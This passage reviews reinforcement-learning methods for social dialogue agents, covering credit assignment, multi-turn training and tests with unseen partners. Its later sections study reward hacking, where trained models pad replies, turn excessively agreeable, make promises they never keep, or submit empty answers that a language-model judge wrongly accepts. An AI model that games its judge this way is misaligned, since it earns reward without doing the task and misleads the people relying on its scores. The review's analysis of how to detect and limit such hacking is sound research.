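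The team tested each of its two ideas alone on the hard set. Simulated continuations without Shapley values scored 6.89, Shapley values without simulated continuations scored 6.96, and both together scored 7.18. However, the team describes the Shapley-only version as using the full conversation's final score as the value of every subset. In that case, no line would add anything to the others, and the formula couldn't distinguish between them. The experiment must have differed from this description, so it's unclear what the 6.96 measures.

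The team concludes from the reasoning models' low scores that social intelligence requires different abilities from analytical reasoning, and that deliberation may interfere with it. The evidence is mixed. With GPT-4o as the partner, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The gap is clearer when each model plays both sides, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, in both tests. But unlike the reasoning models, SAVOIR was trained on a reward derived from the same kind of judge that scored the test. Adaptive Social Learning's score of 7.50 and the benefit of reasoning traces in *RLVER* also suggest that reasoning can help once a model trains on the task. All five reasoning models are more than a year old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

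### Whether a judge's hindsight measures an effect

A judge that reads a finished conversation can tell that Sam agreed right after Rosa's offer, but not whether he would have agreed without it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, call this the difference between skill and luck. In their simplest test, an agent's first move determines whether the reward depends on its last move or on a coin toss. When it depends on the coin toss, the last move has no effect, but several established methods still give that move credit for a win. The judge in *Sotopia-RL* has the same difficulty, and its instructions make the problem worse by telling it to count a line as effective when the partner responds well.

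Shah cites a benchmark in which the best language-model judge identified the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14 percent of the time. Those agents used software tools, and a persuasive line in a conversation may be easier to identify than a faulty step in a long chain of tool calls. *Sotopia-RL* reports that GPT-4o's ratings of utterances correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with those of four human annotators on 20 conversations. The judge therefore rates utterances much as people do, but neither can see how the conversation would have gone if an utterance had been different.

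The reward model reduces the problem somewhat because it has to predict the judge's rating without seeing the rest of the conversation. If an offer succeeds by luck in one conversation and fails in a similar one, the reward model learns something close to the average. *SAVOIR*'s objection that *Sotopia-RL* only looks backward is therefore too strong. But averaging can't remove a consistent bias. If the judge always credits the line just before an agreement, the reward model will learn to do the same.

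The best evidence for hindsight is an experiment in which the judge rated each utterance without seeing what followed. An agent trained on those ratings scored 6.69 on the hard set, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone, while the agent trained on ratings made with hindsight scored 7.81. The ratings were clearly more useful when the judge knew how the conversation went. But GPT-4o both supplied the ratings and scored the final conversations, so the gain doesn't establish that the ratings identified the lines that changed the partner's mind.

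SAVOIR comes closer to measuring an effect because it changes the conversation and observes what happens, but its weakness is that it deletes lines. Li and colleagues instead replace a move with another that the agent could have made, then let events continue. They tested this only in small artificial environments, but in a dialogue it would avoid the problem of Mia's missing offer. However, Shah points out that replacing an early line also changes everything that follows, so even an irrelevant greeting can seem to matter if a later, decisive line happens to come out differently.

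Another option is to score each utterance by the partner's reaction. In *EIBench* (2026), a simulated user updates its emotional state after every reply, and training rewards the reply according to the change. This doesn't require judging earlier replies in hindsight, but it measures only the immediate reaction. An honest answer that upsets the user but helps them two turns later would lose credit at first, though *EIBench* also rewards the final outcome.

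Checking the judge's ratings directly would take fairly little compute, because it would need only a sample of lines. A researcher could replay Rosa's conversation 20 times with her offer and 20 times with other things she might have said, then check whether the difference in average scores matches the judge's rating. Neither *Sotopia-RL* nor *SAVOIR* reports such a test. *SAVOIR* does report a study in which five people compared how fairly two reward models assigned credit in 14 scenarios. They preferred SAVOIR's model in 67 percent of the comparisons and the baseline in 16 percent, but this only measures which division of credit looks more plausible to a reader.

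## Training over whole conversations and against changing partners

*Sotopia-RL* and *SAVOIR* train an agent one reply at a time on stored dialogues, so the agent never has to deal with a partner's reaction to its replies. For example, a buyer may stop sharing information after the seller calls an offer ridiculous, but the agent practises recovering from this only if a stored dialogue contains it. A concession can also look like a loss when the seller makes it but benefit the seller three lines later. A reward model can learn to anticipate such effects, but it learns them from conversations between other agents, and its predictions go out of date as the agent changes.

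In multi-turn training, the agent instead plays each conversation to the end with a partner, and the algorithm then trains on all of the agent's lines. As in the previous section, the difficulty is that the result comes late and training has to attribute it to the lines that led to it.

### How SocialRL passes a result back

*SocialRL* uses PPO, which trains a second model, the value network, to estimate how much reward the agent can still expect at each point in a conversation. Training ran for 100 steps, each with four conversations in each of 265 scenes, for a total of about 106,000 conversations.

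After each of the agent's lines, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities: progress towards the goal, choice of tactic, sensitivity to the partner, consistency with the character, coherence, and the quality of the line as a turn in a conversation. A quality's score $r_{t,i}$ is the share of its criteria that the line passes. The same model sets the weights $w_{t,i}$, favoring rapport early in the conversation, the goal in the middle and a balanced ending. The reward for line $t$ is

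$$R_t = 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\,r_{t,i} \;+\; R_{\text{outcome}} \text{ (last line only)}$$

The value network's estimate $V(s_t)$ before line $t$ then turns these rewards into advantages:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is how much better the expected outcome is after the line than before it. The advantage $A_t$ adds to this the $\delta$ values from later turns, multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ for each turn of delay. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are 0.95, so $\gamma\lambda$ is about 0.90.

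Suppose someone selling a bicycle offers free delivery, then asks for the full price in return, and the buyer accepts. The table leaves out the rewards for individual lines and counts a successful outcome as 1.

| Seller's line | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers free delivery | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.37 |
| Asks for the full price | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
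| Confirms the sale | 0.8 | 1 (result) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The free delivery offer has a positive advantage, despite its bad immediate effect, because the request that followed worked so well. Training therefore makes the offer more likely. As the value network is trained on more conversations like this one, it should also stop predicting a loss after the offer.

The reward formula has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. The outcome counts once, but the rewards for individual lines add up and are never negative. Suppose every line passes 80 percent of its criteria and so earns 0.24. With the discount of 0.95 per turn, a conversation that succeeds at the agent's fourth line is worth about 1.75 at the start, while one that fails after twelve lines is worth about 2.21. An agent could therefore earn more by prolonging a pleasant conversation than by succeeding quickly. One of the six qualities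 penalizes stalling, which may be enough to prevent this, but the paper doesn't report whether conversations grew longer during training.

### What SocialRL gained, and from which part

The team trained four small models and tested them with four partners: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-5.5. The table shows the Qwen2.5-7B agent's results, averaged over the partners. The team retrained the rival methods on the same model and data, including ArCHer, an earlier multi-turn method that learns only from the outcome. The first two columns come from 259 new scenarios, where a judge counts a goal as reached only if it can quote the partner agreeing. AgentSense has scenes adapted from film and television scripts.

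| Method | Goal reached (%) | Relationship (−100 to 100) | AgentSense, goal reached (%) | SOTOPIA hard set, goal (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3 | 31.1 | 58.4 | 4.55 |
| Imitating GPT-4o | 47.4 | 29.2 | 61.8 | 4.68 |
| SDPO | 43.9 | 31.0 | 61.3 | 4.35 |
| *Sotopia-RL* | 48.6 | 26.0 | 64.1 | 5.09 |
| ArCHer | 41.6 | 29.4 | 55.9 | 4.71 |
| *SocialRL* | 52.3 | 35.8 | 66.7 | 5.99 |
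| GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 38.8 | 91.7 | 7.99 |

*Sotopia-RL* reached more goals than the untrained model but damaged the relationship with the partner, while *SocialRL* improved both. *SocialRL* outscored *Sotopia-RL* on reaching goals by 3.7 points on the new scenarios and 2.6 on AgentSense. The 9.2-point gain that *SocialRL* reports is over untrained models, averaged across four benchmarks and four agents. The smallest agent, Gemma-3-4B, gained 21.8 points on two of the benchmarks, and without that agent the average gain is about 6.4 points.

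Training did not help in every setting. On the hard set with GPT-5.5 as the partner, the Qwen3-8B agent's goal score fell from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma's from 7.05 to 6.22. The paper emphasizes that the trained Qwen3-8B agent beat the imitation model there by 0.83 points, but the imitation model was built on the weaker Qwen2.5-7B.

The ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, all use the Qwen2.5-7B agent with GPT-5.5 as its partner.

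| Version | Goal reached (%) | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5 | 45.8 |
| *Sotopia-RL* (single-turn) | 60.5 | 39.4 |
| Multi-turn PPO, outcome reward only | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Multi-turn GRPO, all rewards | 53.4 | 43.6 |
| Without the reward for goal progress | 55.3 | 48.6 |
| Without the reward for sensitivity to the partner | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Best fixed weights | 60.9 | 46.8 |
| Full *SocialRL* | 63.3 | 51.6 |

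Training on whole conversations did not produce the gain by itself. With only an outcome reward, multi-turn training barely improved on the untrained model and did much worse than single-turn *Sotopia-RL*. The rewards for individual lines therefore matter a great deal, and they might work nearly as well in single-turn training. The team did not test that combination, so it is unclear how much the agent gained from practising full conversations.

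Replacing PPO with GRPO also removed nearly all of the gain. The team attributes this to GRPO comparing every conversation with the same group average. By the sixth line, one conversation may be close to agreement while another has turned into a quarrel. A good attempt to end the quarrel can then score below the average, and a careless line in the friendly conversation can score above it. PPO instead compares each line with the value network's estimate for that situation. The team derives that GRPO's updates have extra noise that grows with the square of the gap between the situation's expected reward and the group average. The derivation assumes an accurate value network, and the team acknowledges that GRPO would be less noisy if the network's errors were larger than that gap. In *RLVER*'s support conversations, PPO beat GRPO when the agent reasoned before replying and lost to it otherwise.

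In one example, Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. The untrained model, playing Ethan, tells Benjamin to take his time, and Benjamin sets himself a one-minute limit. The judge gives Ethan 0 because the solution wasn't his. The trained model proposes a timer, Benjamin suggests ninety seconds, and Ethan agrees and rules out "deep dives", so the judge gives him 1. But in that conversation Benjamin had already invited Ethan to call a timer if he stalled, so the trained model mainly acted on that invitation. The team lists excessive compromise, rigidity after unexpected moves and forgetting in very long dialogues as remaining weaknesses.

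### One model in every role

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself. In *One Model, All Roles*, a single Qwen2.5-7B model plays every participant in a SOTOPIA conversation, each with its own character and private goal. In each turn, all participants write at the same time and then see what the others wrote. This is convenient for computation but unlike a real negotiation, since a buyer and a seller can name new prices simultaneously. The conversation ends after at most five turns each. GPT-5 then gives every participant SOTOPIA's seven scores, and the aggregate is that participant's only reward.

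GRPO doesn't fit this arrangement because it needs independent attempts at one task, and here the participants shape each other's results. The team uses PPO, but ordinary PPO would treat the conversation as one long string of tokens, which makes the advantages very noisy. With lines of 40 tokens, a reward that shrank by 5 percent at each token would also reach the first of five lines at less than a thousandth of its strength. The team therefore computes the advantage in two stages:

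1. Each turn counts as one step, and its value is the value network's estimate at the turn's last token. The final score goes to the last turn and passes back from turn to turn, with a decay factor of 0.9.
2. Each turn's advantage becomes a reward at the end of that turn, and the usual calculation spreads it over the turn's tokens.

Leaving the value network's estimates aside, a line $k$ turns before the end receives $0.9^k$ of the final score.

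| Turns before the end ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score ($0.9^k$) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

In a five-turn conversation, the opening line still gets about two thirds of the credit. In a full SOTOPIA conversation, where an agent speaks up to ten times, it would get 39 percent. The decay depends only on position, so a tactless opening and a clever one get the same share of credit for a good result unless the value network distinguishes them. To limit this, GPT-5 also checks every line for naturalness, reasoning, format and signs of degeneration, and a line that fails gets no credit for a good ending.

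A model trained by self-play is hard to test against itself, because when two copies haggle over a car, one copy's gain is the other's loss. The team instead had the self-play model and a *Sotopia-RL* model each hold 100 conversations with the untrained model. The self-play model did moderately better on the scores used in training, and led by more on five scores that were not: compromise, persuasion, promises that help to reach agreement, empathy, and the search for mutual benefit. The largest gain was in compromise. In one conversation, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50, so the seller offers $1.80 for a bulk order with delivery included. In another, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises a salad bar tomorrow.

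The team describes these behaviors as emerging without direct supervision, even though the characters have competing goals. However, the reward probably encouraged them, because it includes a relationship score that both copies can raise at once, and the judge gives partial credit for partly achieved goals. A character can also promise a salad bar for tomorrow without having to provide it, because the conversation ends first.

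It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The model went through supervised fine-tuning before self-play, and the team doesn't report how it behaved after that stage alone. Self-play training was then a single pass over about 3,200 samples at a very low learning rate. GPT-5 models were the judges in both training and testing, which may have favored this agent over the *Sotopia-RL* one. The team also trained a model on Werewolf in the same way, which a later section covers.

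### Deciding how much to reason before speaking

*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* argues that single-turn training can be enough. The agent trains on one reply at a time, using dialogues cut off at many different stages, and a judge rewards each reply for how much it advances the final goal. The agent's goal score on the hard set fell from 7.85 to 7.12 when training used only dialogues from a fixed stage, and to 7.21 when the reward used absolute scores instead of progress.

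The main idea is to let the agent choose how much to think before it speaks. It starts each turn by naming one of four modes:

- **Intuitive response**: it answers immediately.
- **Intentional analysis**: it considers what the partner wants and which style suits its character.
- **Strategic adaptation**: it also reviews the history, its goal and the current situation, and picks a strategy.
- **Prospective deduction**: it drafts several strategies, imagines how each would play out and combines the results.

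The agent first learns the modes by imitating examples from a stronger model. Ordinary GRPO training then made it drift towards using the most elaborate mode for everything, even simple tasks, because GRPO's advantage doesn't account for which mode produced a reply. The team's algorithm, AMPO, keeps GRPO's sample-level advantage and adds a mode-level one, which compares each mode's average reward with the average over all modes.

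Suppose four replies to the same dialogue use two modes:

| Mode | Reward | Mode-level advantage | Sample-level advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | 0.4 | −1 | −1.41 | −2.41 |
| Intuitive | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Deductive | 0.6 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Deductive | 0.8 | +1 | +1.41 | +2.41 |

The two replies with a reward of 0.6 are equally good, but training discourages the quick one and reinforces the elaborate one because elaborate replies did better on average. If all four rewards are equal, the mode-level advantage depends on length instead. With average lengths of 100 and 900 tokens, the quick mode would get +0.76 and the elaborate one −0.76. According to the text, this rule applies when the modes' average rewards are similar, but the formula requires every reward to be identical. A judge's graded scores will seldom tie exactly, so the formula as printed would rarely favor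 the shorter mode.

The table shows the goal scores of Qwen2.5-7B agents talking to copies of themselves, and how many tokens they used per turn.

| Training | All scenarios | Hard set | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive mode only | 8.55 | 7.08 | 101 |
| Intentional mode only | 8.71 | 7.28 | 572 |
| Strategic mode only | 8.81 | 7.43 | 736 |
| Deductive mode only | 8.86 | 7.62 | 972 |
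| GRPO, free-form reasoning | 8.88 | 7.32 | 866 |
| GRPO, four modes | 8.87 | 7.44 | 905 |
| AMPO, four modes | 8.95 | 7.85 | 647 |

AMPO scored highest and used 29 percent fewer tokens than GRPO with the same modes. The deductive mode, which reasons more than the intuitive mode, scored 0.31 points higher across all scenarios and 0.54 points higher on the hard set, but it used almost ten times as many tokens. In everyday conversations, an agent that answers at once therefore scores only slightly lower.

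The trained agent reasoned in depth mostly at the start of a conversation. It used the deductive mode in 53 percent of the first four turns and the intuitive mode in half of turns 14 to 20, when the goals were often already settled. Three annotators preferred its conversations to those of three rival agents on goals, relationships and material benefit.

### Partners the agent has not met

Training with a single fixed partner takes few resources, but the agent may learn that partner's habits instead of a general skill. Copies of the agent improve along with it, but they share its weaknesses and may respond well to a style that nobody else would. A varied population of partners should make it harder for the agent to rely on any one partner's habits. People are the partners who matter most, but 106,000 training conversations are too many to hold with them.

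In *Adaptive Social Learning*, the agents' scores depended on their partners. AMPO raised the Qwen agent's score on the hard set by 0.71 points over imitation alone when its partner was a copy of itself, but by 0.35 when its partner was GPT-4o. The Llama agent's gain fell from 0.85 to 0.54. The paper gets its 15.6 percent lead over GPT-4o by comparing the Llama agent talking to itself with GPT-4o talking to itself. When both had GPT-4o as the partner, the lead was 10 percent.

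*SAVOIR* tested its agent with newer partners. The agent's goal score on the hard set was 7.18 with GPT-4o and 6.64 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Compared with the Claude score, it was 10.7 percent lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8 percent lower, at about 5.5, with Gemini 3 Pro. The paper concludes that training with a fixed set of partners may not prepare an agent for more skilled ones, and suggests a curriculum of varied partners. However, it doesn't report how an untrained agent scores with the two Gemini models, so the decline may just mean that they concede less to any agent.

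A more capable partner isn't always harder to work with, either. On *SocialRL*'s 259 new scenarios, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent reached its goal 33.5 percent of the time with a copy of itself and 52.5 percent with GPT-5.5, presumably because GPT-5.5 is better at finding agreements. But on the hard set, where the goals conflict more, all four trained agents did worse with GPT-5.5 than with Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's wording suggests that the four test partners also took part in training, so these results aren't a clean test of how the agents do with unseen partners.

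Results on other tasks are more encouraging. *Adaptive Social Learning* tested its agents, without further training, on two bargaining games from the NegotiationArena benchmark, with GPT-4o as the partner. One game is a sale, and in the other, Ultimatum, the players must agree on how to divide a sum of money.

| Qwen2.5-7B agent | Sale: own profit | Sale: total profit | Sale: wins (%) | Ultimatum: own profit | Ultimatum: total profit | Ultimatum: wins (%) |
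|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.90 | 13.87 | 38.1 | 14.23 | 32.68 | 8.1 |
| GRPO | 16.75 | 23.67 | 52.6 | 34.65 | 76.88 | 25.1 |
| AMPO | 17.94 | 23.96 | 54.6 | 35.71 | 79.23 | 28.4 |

Training with GRPO produced most of the same improvement, so the improvement reflects the training in general more than the choice of modes. If total profit is the sum of the two sides' profits, the AMPO agent earned more mainly by reaching more agreements. Its share of the total hardly changed in Ultimatum (44 percent before training, 45 after) and fell from 86 to 75 percent in the sale. On DEMO, a benchmark of 2,000 dialogues, half of them in Chinese, the gains over the untrained models were small, between 0.16 and 0.42 points out of 10.

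AgentSense, the benchmark of film and television scenes, is the corresponding test for *SocialRL*. All four agents improved on it. Gemma gained the most, at 21.8 points, and Llama-3.1-8B, which already reached 86 percent of its goals, gained the least, at 1.2. *One Model, All Roles* reports no test of its SOTOPIA agent on another task or with any partner except the untrained model.

None of these teams had people talk to a trained agent. Their human raters compared finished conversations, rated replies or checked the automatic scores. Testing agents with people is possible, since Zhou and colleagues had people play SOTOPIA characters opposite GPT-4 in 2023. It would be a demanding test, because people wrote much shorter turns than GPT-4, and an agent that has practised only with language models has had little experience of such short turns.

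## How agents exploit the language models that judge them

A judge that rates a conversation has only the transcript and the characters' profiles, so it can't check whether a seller will deliver the bicycle or whether a buyer who wrote "that sounds fair" is satisfied. An agent can therefore raise its reward by getting sentences that score well into the transcript. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

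Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for a response $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training increases $J$, whichever term the increase comes from. Reward hacking occurs when $B$ keeps rising while $r_{\text{true}}$ stalls or falls. The biases can include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that praise themselves.

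Length is the best-studied bias, and its direction depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers and measured each judge's preference on a scale where 0 is neutral. Three judges favored the padded version, by 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was about neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that a GPT-5 judge gave lower scores to longer replies in simulated customer complaints. An agent might therefore learn to write answers that are too long or too short, depending on which judge it is trained against.

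Judges may also favor text written by their own model, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found for judges that read images as well as text. The same model often supplies both the training reward and the final score, as GPT-4o did in *Sotopia-RL*, so any bias that the agent exploits in training also raises its test score.

### A dialogue model trained against a small judge

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) documented reward hacking in everyday conversation. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write the next line of a dialogue written by people. GRPO compared 16 candidate lines each time. The judge, an untrained copy of the same model, gave each candidate up to 1 point for resembling the line the person actually wrote and up to 1 for including all of its information.

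The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for models that answered directly and 1.8 for models that wrote a reasoning trace first. Two people then compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the model's line and the average log-probability that each model gave to the real line (closer to 0 is better).

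| Training | Log-probability of the real line | Model's line chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge, no trace | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge, with trace | −10.2 | 0 |
| Imitating the real lines | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Rewarding traces that make the real line more likely | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The log-probabilities alone are weak evidence, because reinforcement learning usually narrows the range of what a model writes, which makes any particular human line less likely. The human comparison is much stronger evidence. People chose the model's line more than a third of the time before training, and never chose it after training against the judge.

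The trained models wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless questions, offered several alternative replies in brackets and repeated earlier turns word for word. The completeness criterion, which doesn't penalize extra content, probably encouraged much of this. In one dialogue, somebody hopes that a runaway cat will come back, and the other person shares the hope and asks about getting another pet. The model can't know what the other person actually said, but a long reply that offers sympathy, asks about the search and mentions other pets is likely to include it.

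Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler hacks and added a reward based on length, but other hacks then appeared. They report that all the hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger judge, though they give no figures. They did not train against Claude because of the cost, so the result shows only that hacks learned on one judge work less well on a better one. A model trained against Claude might have found different hacks.

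The team had checked Claude's scores beforehand against human ratings of 50 lines. The correlations were over 0.5 for similarity and completeness but only about 0.35 for intention and style, so the team dropped the last two. It chose the Qwen judge because Qwen's scores correlated with Claude's at over 0.5. Such checks cover the kind of lines that models write before training, and training then moves the model towards lines that the judge scores wrongly.

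This experiment rewarded the model for matching a known line, while agents in SOTOPIA pursue a goal. The judge was also very small. Both differences limit how far the result extends, but an agent with a social goal could use padding and excessive agreeableness just as easily.

### Does scoring several qualities prevent reward hacking?

*Sotopia-RL* argues that rewarding agents for their relationship and knowledge scores as well as their goal score reduces reward hacking. Its evidence is tests of the agents with five judges and five partners, and human ratings of conversations. The table shows goal scores on SOTOPIA's hard set for agents trained on the goal score alone and for agents trained on all three scores.

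| Rater | Goal score only | Three scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

The agreement among judges rules out the possibility that the agent exploits a quirk of GPT-4o alone, but not that it exploits a weakness all five share. Human ratings showed almost none of the improvement that every judge's ratings showed, as we would expect if the judges shared a weakness. GPT-4o's average exceeded the human average by 1.41 points for the goal-only agent and by 1.92 for the three-score agent, so the extra scores made the overrating worse on this measure.

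However, the human sample of 28 conversations per agent is too small to settle the matter. If people's ratings vary by about 2.5 points from one conversation to the next (a guess), each average has a standard error of about 0.5, so the true difference could easily be 0.6 or zero. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's also supports the team's claim. It was 0.75 for the goal-only agent and 0.87 for the three-score agent, so GPT-4o may have ranked the three-score agent's conversations more accurately even while overrating them.

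The agents' replies also became much longer. The imitation-trained agent averaged 37 words per utterance, the goal-only agent 52 and the three-score agent 77. Conversations grew from 14 turns to over 19, close to SOTOPIA's limit of 20. The team presents this as evidence that the agent did not collapse into short, templated replies, but it could equally be padding. Length alone probably doesn't explain the higher scores, though, because Claude and GPT-4o also preferred the three-score agent, and neither favored padded answers in *Judging the Judges*.

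The three-score agent's poor secret-keeping is consistent with the human ratings. The two extra scores seem to cause it, because the goal-only agent's secrets score stayed at −0.06 on all 90 scenarios. Both extra scores may reward openness.

The results with other partners are less uniform than the team suggests. The three-score agent beat the imitation-trained one with all five partners, but its lead ranged from 0.17 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.48 with GPT-4o. When the *SocialRL* team retrained the method and tested it with four partners, it beat imitation by a large margin with one (6.92 against 5.17) and by a moderate margin with another. It matched imitation with a third and scored lower with GPT-5.5 (4.34 against 5.11).

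A fair test of the claim would have people and judges rate the same conversations, from goal-only and three-score agents trained several times each. With the same guess about how much ratings vary, detecting a difference of 0.6 points four times in five would take

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2.5^2}{0.6^2} \approx 270$$

conversations per agent, or fewer if both agents played the same scenarios with the same characters. It should also measure the gap between judge and people during training as well as at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar without people. Every 20 training steps, it has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses, and it tracks how much the first overrates them. It cautions that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either.

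### Better judges and incomplete criteria

*SocialRL* scores each line against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Rubrics make a judge's task more specific, which might limit hacking, but most of the evidence on whether they do comes from tasks other than conversation.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76 to 83 percent of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent. At each checkpoint, the team counted how many of the judge's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

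With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge it didn't grow, staying between 15 and 28 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited a requirement when the answer met only part of it, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted an answer on roughly the right topic. The team trained each version only once, but the weak-judge result in medicine also held for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

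A more accurate judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged without one. The trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.07 points on a 7-point scale) but less factually correct (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91). About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to errors or things it should avoid. Gandhi and colleagues' completeness score is lopsided in the same way, and so is *Sotopia-RL*'s reward, which can't go below zero for any line.

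Wang, Hao and colleagues studied this process by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical questions, using an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was either certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478.

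In the instruction-following runs, the hacked models scored 23.7 to 27.3 on a separate test, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus and 31.7 before any training. How early the hacking began depended on how often the feature already accompanied good answers. The favored words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and the model began to exploit them at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in failed ones, and the model didn't begin to exploit it until step 478.

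If this pattern holds in conversation, an agent should quickly learn to be warm and agreeable, because friendly lines usually do accompany successful negotiations. This is an inference, since the study included no conversations. The mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues classified may also carry over to conversation. A judge would be making a similar mistake if it credited an agent for "finding out the partner's concern and addressing it" when the agent only found out the concern, but no one has counted how often that happens.

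### Predicting which weakness an agent will find

Researchers can test a judge for weaknesses before training, but a long list of weaknesses doesn't show which ones matter. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict this. They reasoned that training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. For a trick that the model writes with probability $p$ and the judge wrongly accepts with probability $f$, the expected number of rewarded attempts among the $N$ responses in a training step is

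$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths questions, with a language model as the only judge of its answers, and sampled 256 responses per step. They examined 14 families of empty answer, such as stray symbols or bare claims of correctness. The untrained model wrote these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they mixed them into its earlier fine-tuning data at controlled rates.

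Suppose the model writes one trick 2 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and the judge accepts them at rates of 61 and 90 percent. Their exposures, or rewarded attempts per step, are 3.1 and 2.3, so the model should exploit the first trick before the second, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate. In the 12 main runs where the model began to exploit the judge, the trick with the highest exposure always came first. Predicting the trick with the highest acceptance rate would have been right in 6 of the 12 runs, and predicting the trick the model wrote most often would have been right in 2.

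A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether models would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9 percent of ordinary answers and another on 93.3 percent, yet models exploited the first in all three runs on hard questions and the second in only one. When the team added a rule that rejected the winning trick, a different trick took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. New hacks similarly followed Gandhi and colleagues' length term.

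Exploitation occurred only on hard questions because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. With eight answers per question, the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard questions, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of nearly 2, compared with about 0.7 on easy questions.

These experiments used one small model and right-or-wrong judgments, and the team planted the tricks. The problem is probably worse in conversation. The maths model had to learn to write stray symbols, but language models already write long, agreeable replies, so the exposure of that kind of trick should be high from the first step. Gandhi and colleagues did not need to plant a trick in their model. The formula would need to change for a judge that scores from 0 to 10, because a trick might gain half a point instead of being accepted or rejected.

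### Remedies and what they achieved

Testing with a different judge can reveal hacking, though not prevent it, and only if that judge doesn't share the first one's weakness. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' instruction-following runs, the self-praising model was much worse at following instructions than the model trained without the bonus, yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a language model (10.5 against 8.5). In the medical-question runs, the self-praising model scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the benchmark exposed the problem there but not in the instruction-following runs. In the complaint-handling study, four judges ranked the agents similarly (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that people would rank them the same way.

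**A better judge for training** had the clearest measured benefit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut the loss in overall quality, as judged without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The team also found a way to decide when to stop training that takes little compute. The model answers with the rubric in view, and the team measures how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the weak judge's scores kept rising to the end of training.

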